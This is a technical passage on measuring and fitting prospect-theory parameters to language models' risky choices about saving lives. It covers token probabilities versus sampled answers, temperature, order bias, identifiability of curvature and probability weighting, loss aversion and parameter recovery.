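where p is the true choice probability. At p = 0.5 the error is 0.16 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 100. Five gambles in ten runs are compatible with any choice probability from about 0.19 to 0.81. A fit combines many prompts, so errors of this size partly cancel out. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* used 10 runs per prompt at temperature 1 and reports that 50 runs changed the results little.

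Small samples work less well when the model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that picks the gamble with probability 0.95 will pick it in all of ten runs 60 percent of the time, and a model that picks it with probability 0.999 will do so 99 percent of the time. Ten identical answers therefore can't distinguish the two models, but token probabilities can. The difference is clearest in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 2.9 for the first model and 6.9 for the second.

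Log-odds are also the natural scale for fitting, because the logistic rule sets them equal to the choice sensitivity times the difference in value:

ln(P(gamble)/P(sure)) = μ · [w(p) · x^α − s^α].

The table applies this to a one-third chance of $600, for a chooser with the 1992 human parameters and μ = 0.1.

| Sure amount | Log-odds of gambling | Probability of gambling | Most likely number of gambles in ten runs |
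|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 8 |
| $200 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 2 |
| $250 | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| $300 | −5.8 | 0.003 | 0 |
| $400 | −10.1 | 0.00004 | 0 |

Ten runs at each of the three highest amounts would probably produce no gambles, so they would show little about the curves beyond the direction of the preference. The log-odds, however, keep falling across these amounts, in steps that depend on α. This difference matters most for models whose choices are nearly deterministic, because they are hard to fit from samples. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the fitted sensitivity of several reasoning models reached 1,000, the upper limit of the search.

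### Preference or confidence about format?

It is less clear that log-odds of 6.9 reflect a stronger preference than log-odds of 2.9, because the odds between "A" and "B" can shift for reasons unrelated to the options. Dividing each letter's probability by the sum of the two corrects only for how likely the model is to answer with either letter at all.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama-2-70B multiple-choice questions about public issues, preceded by a made-up example with the answer "C". The most probable letter was then "C" about 85 percent of the time. When they left out the example and told the model to start with a single letter, it was "C" 32 percent of the time, so the example had changed the log-odds even though the questions were the same.

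Training can also make a model's probabilities more extreme. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real people's opinions are. If training multiplies all log-odds by the same factor, a freely fitted μ absorbs the factor and the curves stay the same. If training raises the model's confidence more on some questions than on others, for instance where the arithmetic is easy, the difference will change the estimates of α and γ.

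An experimenter can test for this by raising the sure amount in steps and checking whether the log-odds keep falling smoothly after the sampled frequency has reached zero. The experimenter should then repeat the test with different labels and wording. If a prompt's log-odds fall from 6.9 to 3 when the labels change from letters to numbers, the log-odds are a poor measure of preference, even if the model still prefers the same option. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption.

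The fitting method determines how much harm a wrong assumption about token probabilities does. Token probabilities can replace the observed share of answers that choose the gamble in the log-likelihood. This fit penalises predicting 0.6 when the token probability is 0.5 about three times as much as predicting 0.99 when it is 0.999. A fit that minimises squared errors in the log-odds instead penalises the error at 0.999 about 32 times as much as the error at 0.5. Its result therefore depends mainly on the most extreme answers, where the link to preference is most doubtful. The likelihood is the safer choice, at least until a test shows that extreme log-odds reflect preference.

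Neither method provides a standard error by itself. Under fixed settings, the same prompt returns the same token probability every time, so repeating the prompt adds no information. The relevant uncertainty is how much the parameters would change with other gambles or wording, and the experimenter has to vary both to measure it.

### What temperature does to the parameters

The softmax formula turns the model's scores into probabilities. If z is the score of a token and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(z/T). In the ratio of two probabilities, everything except the two scores cancels, so

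ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (z_A − z_B)/T.

The temperature therefore divides the log-odds between the two options. If the logistic rule describes the choices at temperature 1, then at temperature T it becomes

ln(P(gamble)/P(sure)) = (μ/T) · [w(p) · x^α − s^α].

Sampling at temperature T changes the choice sensitivity from μ to μ/T and leaves α and γ the same. In the example with a sure $200, the model gambles in 23 percent of runs at temperature 1, 8 percent at 0.5 and 35 percent at 2. The certainty equivalent doesn't change, because the log-odds at that point are zero and dividing them by T still gives zero.

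This only works if the fit can adjust μ. Wang, Lin and colleagues held μ at 1 but sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes the log-odds of a model that answers directly 1.43 times as large as at temperature 1. The other parameters had to account for the increase, so the estimates of α, γ and λ for the same models would probably have been different at temperature 1.

The derivation also assumes that the model makes the choice in a single token. If the model reasons first, the temperature changes the reasoning it writes, and the effect on the choice probability no longer follows a simple formula. The relation also fails under a setting, offered by many interfaces, that discards unlikely tokens before the draw, because this can reduce a small probability to zero. Wasson and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for every model they reached through a company's interface, to get unscaled probabilities.

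### Correcting for the order of the options

Language models often favour an option because of its position or label. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the order of the options had almost no effect on the choices of reasoning models, but it strongly influenced conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the results, and the outcome depends heavily on which quantity they average.

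Suppose the true log-odds of gambling are 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, and the model has a bias of 3 toward whichever option comes first. With the gamble first, the log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4 and the probability is 0.98. With the gamble second, they are 1 − 3 = −2 and the probability is 0.12. The average of the two probabilities is 0.55, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.20. The average of the two log-odds is

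(4 + (−2))/2 = 1,

the true value.

Averaging the probabilities does not move the point of indifference. If the true log-odds are zero, the two probabilities are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, so certainty equivalents do not change. But averaging distorts the strength of preferences unevenly. With the same bias, true log-odds of 5 come out as 2.8. A preference five times as strong as another then looks nearly 14 times as strong, and this distortion may change the estimates of α and γ.

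Averaging the log-odds assumes that the bias is additive, so that it raises the log-odds in one order by as much as it lowers them in the other. But a model might instead ignore the options in half of all runs and pick the first one. If its true log-odds are again 1, it gambles with probability 0.87 when the gamble comes first and 0.37 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds then gives 0.66 instead of 1. The averaged probability of 0.62 is exactly what the logistic rule with a lapse rate of one half predicts, so a fit that includes lapses can recover the true value.

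The experimenter can see which description is better by taking half the difference between the log-odds in the two orders and comparing it across prompts. This half-difference is always 3 in the example of additive bias. For the model that picks the first option in half of all runs, it rises from 1.2 to 2.9 as the true log-odds rise from 1 to 5.

Sampled answers make the correction harder. In the additive example, there is an 83 percent chance that all ten runs with the gamble first would choose the gamble, which would make the estimated log-odds infinite. The solution is to estimate the bias together with μ, α and γ, as a parameter in the logistic rule that is added when the gamble comes first and subtracted when it comes second.

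Averaging cannot fix answers that have no consistent pattern. Wasson and colleagues showed five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as loyalty and physical care, and had six levels of severity. The researchers read the token probabilities for both orders of each pair and checked whether the preferences formed a single ranking, without cycles in which A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

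In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the cycles that prevented one. With probabilities averaged over both orders and all six severity levels, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Order bias may not be the only cause, because the averaging also covered severity. Still, anyone fitting curves should also fit each order separately, since the averaged answers can look coherent when the answers in each order are not. Order effects also matter in a dispute over GPT-4o-mini's choices between lives and money.

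### When the first token is not the answer

A model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "I" instead of an option letter. The letters still have some probability, and dividing each letter's probability by their sum can make tiny probabilities look like a choice. If "A" has a probability of 0.002, "B" has 0.001 and "I" has 0.95, the normalised probability of "A" is 67 percent, even though the model will almost certainly begin with a different word, quite possibly as the start of a refusal.

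Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often the most probable answer letter at the first token differs from the choice in the written reply. They put 414 survey questions about public issues to six open models, shuffling the answer options ten times. The two differed in up to 66 percent of cases for Llama-2-7B and 13 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch.

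They also used a standard knowledge test that includes a set of moral scenarios. Llama-2-7B refused to answer any of the questions in that set, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each. If the questions had been about saving lives, the same procedure could have produced a value function for the model even though it had refused to choose.

The written answers in these experiments came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the model would have written a letter if one had been the most probable token overall. Most of the mismatches must therefore come from replies that began with something else. The exceptions are replies that name one option and then switch to another, or that use "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A difficult choice". Checking the total probability of the valid answers should therefore catch most mismatches. *Prompt framing governs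 LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does this and excludes a prompt from analyses that need the full distribution if the total is below 0.90.

Such failures seem to be rarer in newer models. Wasson and colleagues told models to respond with only a number, and the two valid answers had an average combined probability of 0.9999 for GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek, 0.989 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.984 for Llama 4. The questions were moral, but none asked the model to decide who would live, so the figures may not hold for prompts that do.

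*Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up to *My Answer is C* by some of the same researchers, found that written answers were also more robust than first-token probabilities when the prompts changed. The two were similarly robust for Mistral, the only model tested in which they matched. Both studies therefore advise against relying on the first token alone. That advice concerns models from 2023 and early 2024, and it applies less to models that reliably begin with a valid label.

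### Why asking the model for its probability is different

The experimenter could also ask the model how likely it would be to choose the gamble, but this measures something other than its choice probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the probabilities that six models assigned to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about them. For example, Hu and Levy measured how probable "arrow" was after "The archer released the", then asked the model which of two words was more likely to come next. The correlation between the two measures weakened as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

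Hu and Levy read token probabilities in both conditions and studied knowledge of language, so their paper does not show that sampled answers are inferior to token probabilities, as its title might suggest. For risky choice, the lesson is that asking a model to state its probabilities is no substitute for measuring them.

Stated probabilities can still be useful for other purposes, such as imitating a population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* asks models to write out how a population's answers would be distributed, citing earlier evidence that this matches human opinion better than token probabilities do. When estimating the model's own curves, a distribution concentrated on one answer is not a problem if the model really does choose that consistently.

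### How studies of moral choices have measured them

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks for help to end her life. They defined an action's probability as the total probability of all replies that express it, in any wording. There are too many such replies to list, and the interfaces for GPT-4 and Claude did not provide token probabilities at the time, so they estimated each action's probability by sampling replies at temperature 1.

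They asked each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the actions. They sampled ten answers per form in the 680 ambiguous scenarios and five in the 687 clear ones. Each ambiguous scenario therefore had 60 answers, which gives a standard error of at most 0.065. They then averaged the probabilities over the six forms. Averaging makes a model that answers firmly but differently in each form look undecided, as in the order-bias example. They therefore measured consistency between forms separately, and found that some small OpenAI models were certain within each form but inconsistent between forms.

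If a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in one of the forms, they recorded a probability of 0.5. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) similarly assigns equal values to all options if it finds no usable token probability for any of them. In a choice between a gamble and a sure number of lives, such a rule would record a refusal as indifference, making the sure number the gamble's certainty equivalent. Anyone fitting curves should therefore treat these cases as missing.

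With token probabilities, researchers can also see how firm a preference is without repeating the question. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, DeepSeek's answers fitted a single ranking in 9 of 12 sets when a probability of at least 0.5 counted as a preference, but in none when every pair had to reach at least 0.9. GPT-5.2 met the stricter standard in 6 of 12 sets.

Zhu and colleagues used sampled choices to map Gemma's preferences and normalised token probabilities to measure how steering changed its decisions. This split is reasonable, because the effect of steering can be small compared with the sampling error of a few runs.

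### Which models still give access

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can read the probability of every token. Most companies that offer models through an interface return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens, and some return none. The table shows what two studies could use.

| Model | Token probabilities returned | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 most probable | *MORABLES* |
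| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 | none | *MORABLES* |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 5 most probable | Wasson and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 5 most probable | Wasson and colleagues |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 8 most probable | Wasson and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 20 most probable | Wasson and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick, run locally | all | Wasson and colleagues |
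| Claude | none | Wasson and colleagues |

Access to token probabilities differs between models and can change over time. Google's interface provided no usable probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash in *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, but it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Wasson and colleagues queried their models between January and April 2026. OpenAI restricted access to the token probabilities of one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. For newer models, an experimenter has to check the interface before designing the study.

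A short list also makes some log-odds impossible to calculate exactly. If the model strongly prefers "A", the token "B" may not be among the five most probable, and its probability is then unknown. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* fills such gaps from the probability left over after the listed tokens. With two options, the missing one can be assigned all of the leftover probability, which is the most it could have. The log-odds are then a lower limit on the strength of the preference, and the fit should treat them as one.

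A model's vocabulary may contain several versions of a label, such as "2" with and without a space before it. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) pools these versions before comparing the answers. If the model has to name a certainty equivalent, the number may consist of several tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* multiplies the tokens' probabilities, so the probability of "23" is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" after "2".

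### Which measure to use

For a model that answers directly, token probabilities are better than sampled answers if the interface lists both answers and their combined probability is close to 1. One reading with the options in each order replaces hundreds of runs, and the experimenter can use the log-odds to correct for additive order bias. The experimenter should still sample answers to some prompts as a check. If the normalised token probability of the gamble is 0.70, 100 runs at temperature 1 should produce between 61 and 79 gambles about 95 percent of the time. Larger gaps on several prompts would suggest that the token probability is not a good measure of the model's choice.

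For reasoning models, and for Claude, sampling is the practical method. Switching off reasoning to get token probabilities changes what the experiment measures. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared versions of the same open models with and without training for reasoning, and the reasoning versions came much closer to maximising expected value. Parameters estimated with reasoning off may therefore not describe the model people use. *General Decision Models* (2026) trains a model without reasoning to match a target distribution at its first answer token. This makes the token more useful for decisions, but the curves would then describe the retrained model.

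The purpose of the experiment can also matter more than convenience. An experimenter studying the shape of the curves needs to measure small differences between prompts, which token probabilities provide with little computation. To predict what a model will recommend as an adviser in a rescue or triage decision, the experimenter should sample complete written replies, using the same reasoning settings and temperature as in actual use. Only complete replies show how often the model refuses or recommends something other than the two options.

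## When can curvature and probability weighting be told apart?

Even perfectly measured choice probabilities may not determine both the value function and the weighting function. In the usual dilemma about saving lives, a change in one can exactly cancel a change in the other, so two different pairs of functions predict the same answer to every question. The parameters are then not identifiable, meaning that even an unlimited amount of such data could not distinguish some sets of parameter values from others.

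### Many pairs of curves for one answer

The certainty equivalent of an all-or-nothing gamble is c = x · w(p)^(1/α). Now multiply α by any positive number k, and raise every weight to the power k:

x · (w(p)^k)^(1/(kα)) = x · w(p)^(1/α).

The k cancels. The new weights still rise with probability, from 0 for impossible outcomes to 1 for certain ones, so they form a valid weighting function.

Suppose a chooser considers a one-third chance of saving 600 people as good as saving 174 for certain. The 1992 human parameters fit this answer, with α = 0.88 and a weight of 0.336, but α = 1 with a weight of 0.290 and α = 0.5 with a weight of 0.538 fit it equally well. Under the first pair, the chooser values each further life slightly less and gives the one-third chance a weight close to its actual probability. Under the second, the chooser values every life equally but underweights the chance. Under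 the third, the chooser values the 600th life much less than the first life and gives the one-third chance a weight above one half.

More gambles of this kind do not help tell curvature and probability weighting apart, whatever their stakes and probabilities, because the same k works for all of them. A chooser who always maximises expected lives saved could have any α, provided w(p) = p^α. With α = 0.5, for example, a one-quarter chance would get a weight of one half.

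Prelec's form shows which part of the weighting function the data do determine. Substituting it into the formula gives

c/x = exp(−(b/α) · (−ln p)^a).

The experimenter can find the bend parameter a from how c/x changes with the probability, but the height parameter b appears only in the ratio b/α. All-or-nothing gambles can therefore show that a model responds too weakly to differences in probability, but not whether its caution comes from pessimism or from valuing each additional life less than the one before.

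Direct choices have the same problem. A chooser prefers the gamble when w(p) · x^α is greater than s^α, and raising both sides to the power k never changes which is greater. The usual rescue dilemmas, such as the disease problem, have this structure.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Many fits would still return a single α for such data because they make an assumption that excludes the alternatives, such as a weighting function with one parameter. If w has the Tversky-Kahneman form, w^k generally doesn't have that form for any γ, so only one of the equivalent pairs remains. Fixing b = 1 in Prelec's form has the same effect.

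However, any pessimism or optimism that the simpler form can't express will bias the estimate of α. Suppose a chooser counts every life equally, so that α = 1, and has Prelec weights with b = 1.5. If the experimenter fixes b at 1, the fit will give α = 1/1.5 = 0.67 and reproduce every answer. The experimenter would conclude that the chooser values each additional life less than the last, when it is only pessimistic about the gamble.

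The choice rule can also help separate curvature from probability weighting. In the logistic rule, the log-odds of gambling are μ · [w(p) · x^α − s^α]. If the experimenter doubles both the number at stake, x, and the sure number, s, the log-odds are multiplied by 2^α, which is 1.84 for α = 0.88 and 1.41 for α = 0.5. The fit can therefore estimate α from how much more consistently the model chooses its preferred option as the numbers grow.

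This works only if firmness depends on the difference between the two values. It could equally depend on their ratio, in which case the log-odds would be

μ · ln(w(p) · x^α / s^α) = μ · [ln w(p) + α · ln x − α · ln s].

Under this rule, doubling both numbers doesn't change the choice probabilities. Multiplying α by k, raising w to the power k and dividing μ by k also leaves them all the same, so curvature and probability weighting again can't be told apart. Prospect theory doesn't determine which rule is right. An α estimated in this way is also valid only if log-odds measure strength of preference, which is doubtful for language models.

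### Gambles in which someone is always saved

It is better to break the tie with different questions. Suppose a gamble saves x people with probability p and otherwise saves y, where y is smaller than x but greater than zero. Its certainty equivalent is

c = [w(p) · x^α + (1 − w(p)) · y^α]^(1/α).

Here k no longer cancels. The table compares the three explanations of the 174-lives answer after matching them in the same way at two other probabilities and then raising the worse outcome from 0 to 100 people saved.

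| Chance of saving 600 | Certainty equivalent if the gamble otherwise saves 0, for all three | Otherwise 100, α = 0.5 | Otherwise 100, α = 0.88 | Otherwise 100, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 243 | 185 | 174 |
| 1/3 | 174 | 317 | 256 | 245 |
| 0.9 | 408 | 482 | 447 | 440 |

An α of 0.5 is now easy to recognise, but the answers for 0.88 and 1 differ by only 7 to 11 people. If the experimenter measures both certainty equivalents at one-third with a standard error of five lives each, the standard error of α is about 0.06. A chooser with α = 0.88 would then be barely distinguishable from one who counts every life equally.

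Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon used gambles of this kind for money in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory* (2008). They kept the probability fixed and varied the outcomes, so they had to estimate only α and the weight of that one probability, without assuming a shape for the weighting function. For gains, they asked 47 students for certainty equivalents of six gambles with even chances and the same six with a two-thirds chance of the better prize.

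In each set of six, only two gambles had a worse prize above zero, so only those two could be used to separate α from the weight. The median student valued an even chance of €10,000 or nothing at €4,215. An even chance of €10,000 or €6,000 should then be worth €7,686 if α is 1, and €7,867 if α is 0.86, the median estimate. The median answer was €7,810, but the middle half of the answers ranged from €7,210 to €8,185. The two predictions differ by only €181, which helps to explain why the estimates of α varied so much, with the middle half between 0.66 and 1.08.

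When Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed that the students took probabilities at face value, the median α was 0.80 in the gambles with even chances and 0.53 in those with two-thirds chances. When they also estimated the probability weights, the value functions from the two sets of gambles no longer differed significantly. They warn that a range of solutions may still fit almost equally well in this type of estimation, although different algorithms gave them stable results.

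The Vietnamese questionnaire that Wang, Lin and colleagues gave to language models also avoids the exact tie between curvature and probability weighting, because every option in its first two series has two prizes above zero. Their difficulties fitting the curves must therefore have other causes.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe proposed a method in 1996 that removes the weighting function from the calculation. The experimenter compares two gambles with the same probability. Suppose one saves 200 people with probability 1/2 and otherwise 100, while the other saves x₁ people with probability 1/2 and otherwise only 50. The experimenter raises x₁ until the model finds the two equally good. Writing w for the weight of the better outcome, this means

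w · [v(x₁) − v(200)] = (1 − w) · [v(100) − v(50)].

The experimenter then replaces the 200 in the first gamble with x₁ and looks for the number x₂ that makes the gambles equally good again. The right-hand side is the same as before, so v(x₂) − v(x₁) must equal v(x₁) − v(200), whatever w is. If every life counts equally, the steps from 200 to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are the same size. If each additional life adds less value than the last, the second step is larger.

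With the 1992 parameters, x₁ is about 279 and x₂ is about 361, so the steps are 79 and 82. With the same weights but α lowered to 0.5, the steps are 130 and 163. The method therefore detects strong curvature easily, but it detects mild curvature only over a long series of steps or with very precise answers.

Because both options are gambles, a fixed preference for sure outcomes can't be mistaken for curvature. But the method can't measure loss aversion, and each question depends on the previous answer, so an error in x₁ carries over to x₂. Abdellaoui and colleagues chose certainty equivalents partly to avoid such carried-over errors, and partly because people find it harder to compare two gambles than a gamble and a sure amount.

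### A small set of rescue gambles

For lives, nine gambles would be enough to estimate both curves. Each saves 600 people with a probability of 0.1, 1/3 or 0.9, and otherwise saves 0, 100 or 300. The three all-or-nothing gambles determine a and the ratio b/α, and the other six allow α and b to be estimated separately. If the model's token probabilities are usable, comparing each gamble with ten sure numbers of lives saved, in both orders, takes 180 prompts. Near the expected certainty equivalents, the sure numbers should be about five lives apart, because the differences to detect are small.

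All nine gambles have the same best outcome, so they don't test whether the value function is a power function. Repeating some of them with every outcome divided or multiplied by ten would test this. Under a power function, the certainty equivalent changes by the same factor. If it doesn't, no single α describes the model's choices.

The prompt also shouldn't say that 100 people are safe either way, because the model may then set them aside and consider only the gamble on the other 500. If it did, a chooser with the 1992 parameters would give a certainty equivalent of 100 + 0.29 × 500, or 245, at a probability of one-third. A chooser with α = 1 would give the same answer, and the two would agree for every other worse outcome, so adding gambles with different worse outcomes couldn't distinguish them. The prompt should instead describe two results of the same action, such as a vaccine that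 saves 600 people if it works fully and 100 if it works partly. Comparing the two wordings would show whether the model sets the 100 aside.

### Loss aversion and choice sensitivity

Loss aversion has an identifiability problem of its own. If the model chooses between s certain deaths and a gamble that costs x lives with probability p and otherwise none, the log-odds of gambling are

μ · [λ · s^α − λ · w(p) · x^α] = μλ · [s^α − w(p) · x^α].

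The data determine only the product μλ, so λ = 2.25 with μ = 0.1 predicts the same choices as λ = 1 with μ = 0.225. Adding choices between gains separates λ from μ only if μ is the same for both kinds of question. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which uses the ratio of two sensitivities in place of λ, needs a similar assumption. A model might answer questions about deaths more consistently for reasons unrelated to loss aversion.

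Mixed gambles, in which the chooser can either gain or lose, measure λ directly. In the last stage of their method, Abdellaoui and colleagues looked for the loss that made people indifferent between receiving nothing and taking an even chance of that loss or a given gain. That loss was typically about half the gain.

For lives, the corresponding gamble would be a treatment with an even chance of saving 100 people or killing some number of others. A chooser with the 1992 parameters would accept up to about 36 deaths. But a model may refuse because it objects to causing any deaths, and this objection would appear in the fit as a large λ. If the model refuses no matter how few people might die, no finite λ fits. Abdellaoui and colleagues had this problem even with money, and had to exclude five students from their analysis of loss aversion because the students wouldn't risk any loss for a gain.

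An experimenter can move the reference point so that a choice involves losses but no killing. Suppose a rescue service saves 200 people a year, and a new system has an even chance of saving 300 or 150. Saving 150 would be a loss compared with the current service. The experimenter has to assume that the model uses 200 people saved as its reference point.

The estimate of λ also depends on which other parameters the fit leaves free. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) point out in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* that the theory can produce loss aversion without λ if the other parameters are free enough. For example, with an exponent of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a loss of 100 counts 1.58 times as much as a gain of 100 even at λ = 1.

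Babula and Park (2025), in *Parameter Interactions in Cumulative Prospect Theory in Relation to Probability Weighting*, fitted eight versions of cumulative prospect theory to the same choices by 70 people. The median λ ranged from 0.49 to 1.05. The versions differed only in how they treated probabilities, so the λ estimates partly reflected probability weighting that the weighting functions couldn't capture. The estimates were most stable with Prelec's two-parameter form and separate curves for gains and losses.

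### Dollars or cents, persons or thousands

If the choice rule leaves out μ, the results of a fit depend on the unit of measurement. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies the difference in value by 100^α, and without μ nothing can offset that change. For a one-third chance of saving 600 people against a sure 200, the 1992 parameters give a difference in value of about −12 when outcomes are counted in persons, so the chooser would practically never gamble. When they are counted in thousands of persons, the difference is −0.03, and the same chooser would gamble 49 percent of the time.

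Leaving μ out of the fit then distorts the estimates of the other parameters. Suppose a chooser with the 1992 parameters and μ = 0.1 gambles in 23 percent of runs. A fit that sets μ = 1 and holds γ at its correct value can reproduce that share with an α of about 0.13 or about 0.99, but not with the true value of 0.88. If lives are counted in thousands, no positive α lets the same fit reproduce the share.

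Wang, Lin and colleagues held the sensitivity parameter μ at 1, and their estimates would probably have been different if they had measured outcomes in cents. Babula and Park's choice rule has no sensitivity parameter, so their estimates also depend in part on measuring outcomes in Polish złoty.

A free μ solves this problem because it can absorb any change of unit, but its value then means little without the unit and α. With α = 0.88, a μ of 0.1 when outcomes are counted in persons becomes about 44 when they are counted in thousands. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, therefore fixes the value of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. This makes sensitivities comparable within a design, but not between designs with different outcomes.

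Even with a free μ, λ depends on the unit if gains and losses have separate exponents. Abdellaoui and colleagues found median exponents of 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses, and a median λ of 2.61 in euros. For a single chooser with these three values, λ would be 1.04 in cents and 10.4 in thousands of euros. Ross and colleagues also used separate exponents for GPT-4, so their estimates of λ apply only to the unit they used. An experimenter can avoid this by using the same exponent for gains and losses, or by reporting how much worse a particular loss is than an equal gain, such as 100 deaths compared with 100 rescues.

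### When the model always makes the same choice

A model that never varies its answers limits the range of possible parameters without determining their values. Suppose it always prefers a one-third chance of saving 600 people to saving 150 for certain, but always prefers saving 200 for certain to the gamble. Its certainty equivalent is then between 150 and 200. If it weights probabilities at their stated values, α can be anything between 0.79 and 1.

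Every value in that range fits the choices perfectly once μ is large enough, and the likelihood keeps rising as μ grows. A maximum-likelihood fit will still return one α, but which one depends on where the search starts or on the upper limit for μ. Helzner notes that a Bayesian fit avoids an infinite μ because its prior, the distribution the researcher assumes before seeing the data, makes very large values improbable. However, the prior also influences which α in the range the fit returns.

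Reporting the whole range and asking further questions to narrow it is more useful. The experimenter can offer 175 certain rescues, then 162 or 187 depending on the answer, and continue halving the interval. Six questions reduce an interval of 50 lives to less than one. These questions matter most for reasoning models, since token probabilities can often be used to narrow the range for models that answer directly.

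### Checking the design with simulated choices

A parameter may be identifiable in principle but impossible to estimate from a realistic number of choices. Experimenters can check for this with parameter recovery before they spend anything on prompts. They pick true parameters, such as α = 0.88, γ = 0.61 and μ = 0.1, and use the choice rule to simulate answers to the planned gambles, with the planned number of runs. They then fit the curves to the simulated answers and compare the estimates with the true values. They repeat this several hundred times, and then do the same for other true values.

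The average error shows whether the estimates are biased, and their spread shows how precise they are. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 percent of the simulations. The estimates of α should also be plotted against the estimated weights. If the points lie along a narrow curve on which a higher α goes with lower weights, the design has not separated curvature from probability weighting.

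If an experiment can recover one set of parameter values, that is little evidence that it can recover others. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* reports that some parameter values of prospect theory are easier to recover than others, and that this varies with the design. For example, the disease problem uses a one-third chance. As γ rises from 0.61 to 1, the Tversky-Kahneman weight of one-third stays between 0.33 and 0.36, so an experiment that asks only about one-third chances could hardly detect even a large difference in γ.

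The choice rule also affects recovery. Researchers cite Broomell and Bhatia (2014), *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data*, for the finding that the rule's parameters can be hard to separate from those of the value function. The simulations should therefore also generate choices with one rule and fit them with another. If both steps always use the same rule, recovery can look excellent even when the estimate of α depends entirely on that rule.

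### How much the design matters

Helzner shows how far identifiability and precision can differ. He studied a related model that includes choice sensitivity, the values of the outcomes, and the chooser's beliefs about the outcomes' probabilities. The model has no weighting function, but beliefs and values trade off in much the same way as w and α do here, because only their combined effect can be estimated from the choices. Adding gambles with stated probabilities makes the values identifiable, since those choices don't depend on the chooser's beliefs.

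Helzner simulated 100 sets of choices to see how much this helps. Replacing 25 of 50 choices with gambles that had stated probabilities narrowed the intervals for the values by only about 0.8 percent, because those 25 choices added very little information. By contrast, doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in the sensitivity by 27 percent. These figures apply to his particular gambles, which he hadn't designed to estimate the values efficiently.

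A common check draws parameters from the prior, simulates choices, and tests whether the estimates of each parameter are as uncertain as they should be. Both versions of the model passed, although the data barely distinguished beliefs from values. The check examines each parameter separately, so it can't show that the data poorly determine two of them together.

Helzner then applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at five sampling temperatures each, with about 300 choices at each temperature. The models decided which insurance claims to investigate and chose between gambles, some of which had unclear probabilities. Temperature affected sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. Helzner could not have estimated the models' beliefs even with more runs of the same prompts, because the beliefs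 had at least 64 free parameters and the 30 claims or gambles provided only 29 independent comparisons.

The design can also determine which theory appears correct. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) simulated certainty equivalents for 50 gambles from two kinds of chooser. One had a curved value function and weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, while the other had a straight value function and Prelec weights with b = 1. The paper then tested how often different criteria identified the right kind. The balanced design had outcomes from 0 to 1 and probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. A second design restricted outcomes to between 0.3 and 0.7, and a third restricted probabilities to between 0.32 and 0.42.

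| Design | True source of the answers | Right by Bayesian information criterion | Right by cross-validation | Right by description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | curved value function | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Balanced | weighting | 98% | 97% | over 99% |
| Narrow outcomes | curved value function | 88% | 56% | 99% |
| Narrow outcomes | weighting | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Narrow probabilities | curved value function | 98% | 99% | 96% |
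| Narrow probabilities | weighting | 88% | 49% | over 99% |

Cross-validation, which predicts answers left out of the fit, detected probability weighting no better than chance when the probabilities covered a narrow range. With so little variation, the true model's parameter was hard to estimate, which made its predictions unstable, and the wrong model often predicted better. An experiment that varies the number of people at stake but keeps the probability near one-third has this narrow range.

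Minimum description length, the method that Cueva recommends, penalises a model according to how many different sets of answers it could have fitted under the experiment's design. The Bayesian information criterion penalises both models equally because each has one parameter. Researchers can calculate the minimum description length penalty before the experiment, so they can also use it to check whether the design favours one explanation.

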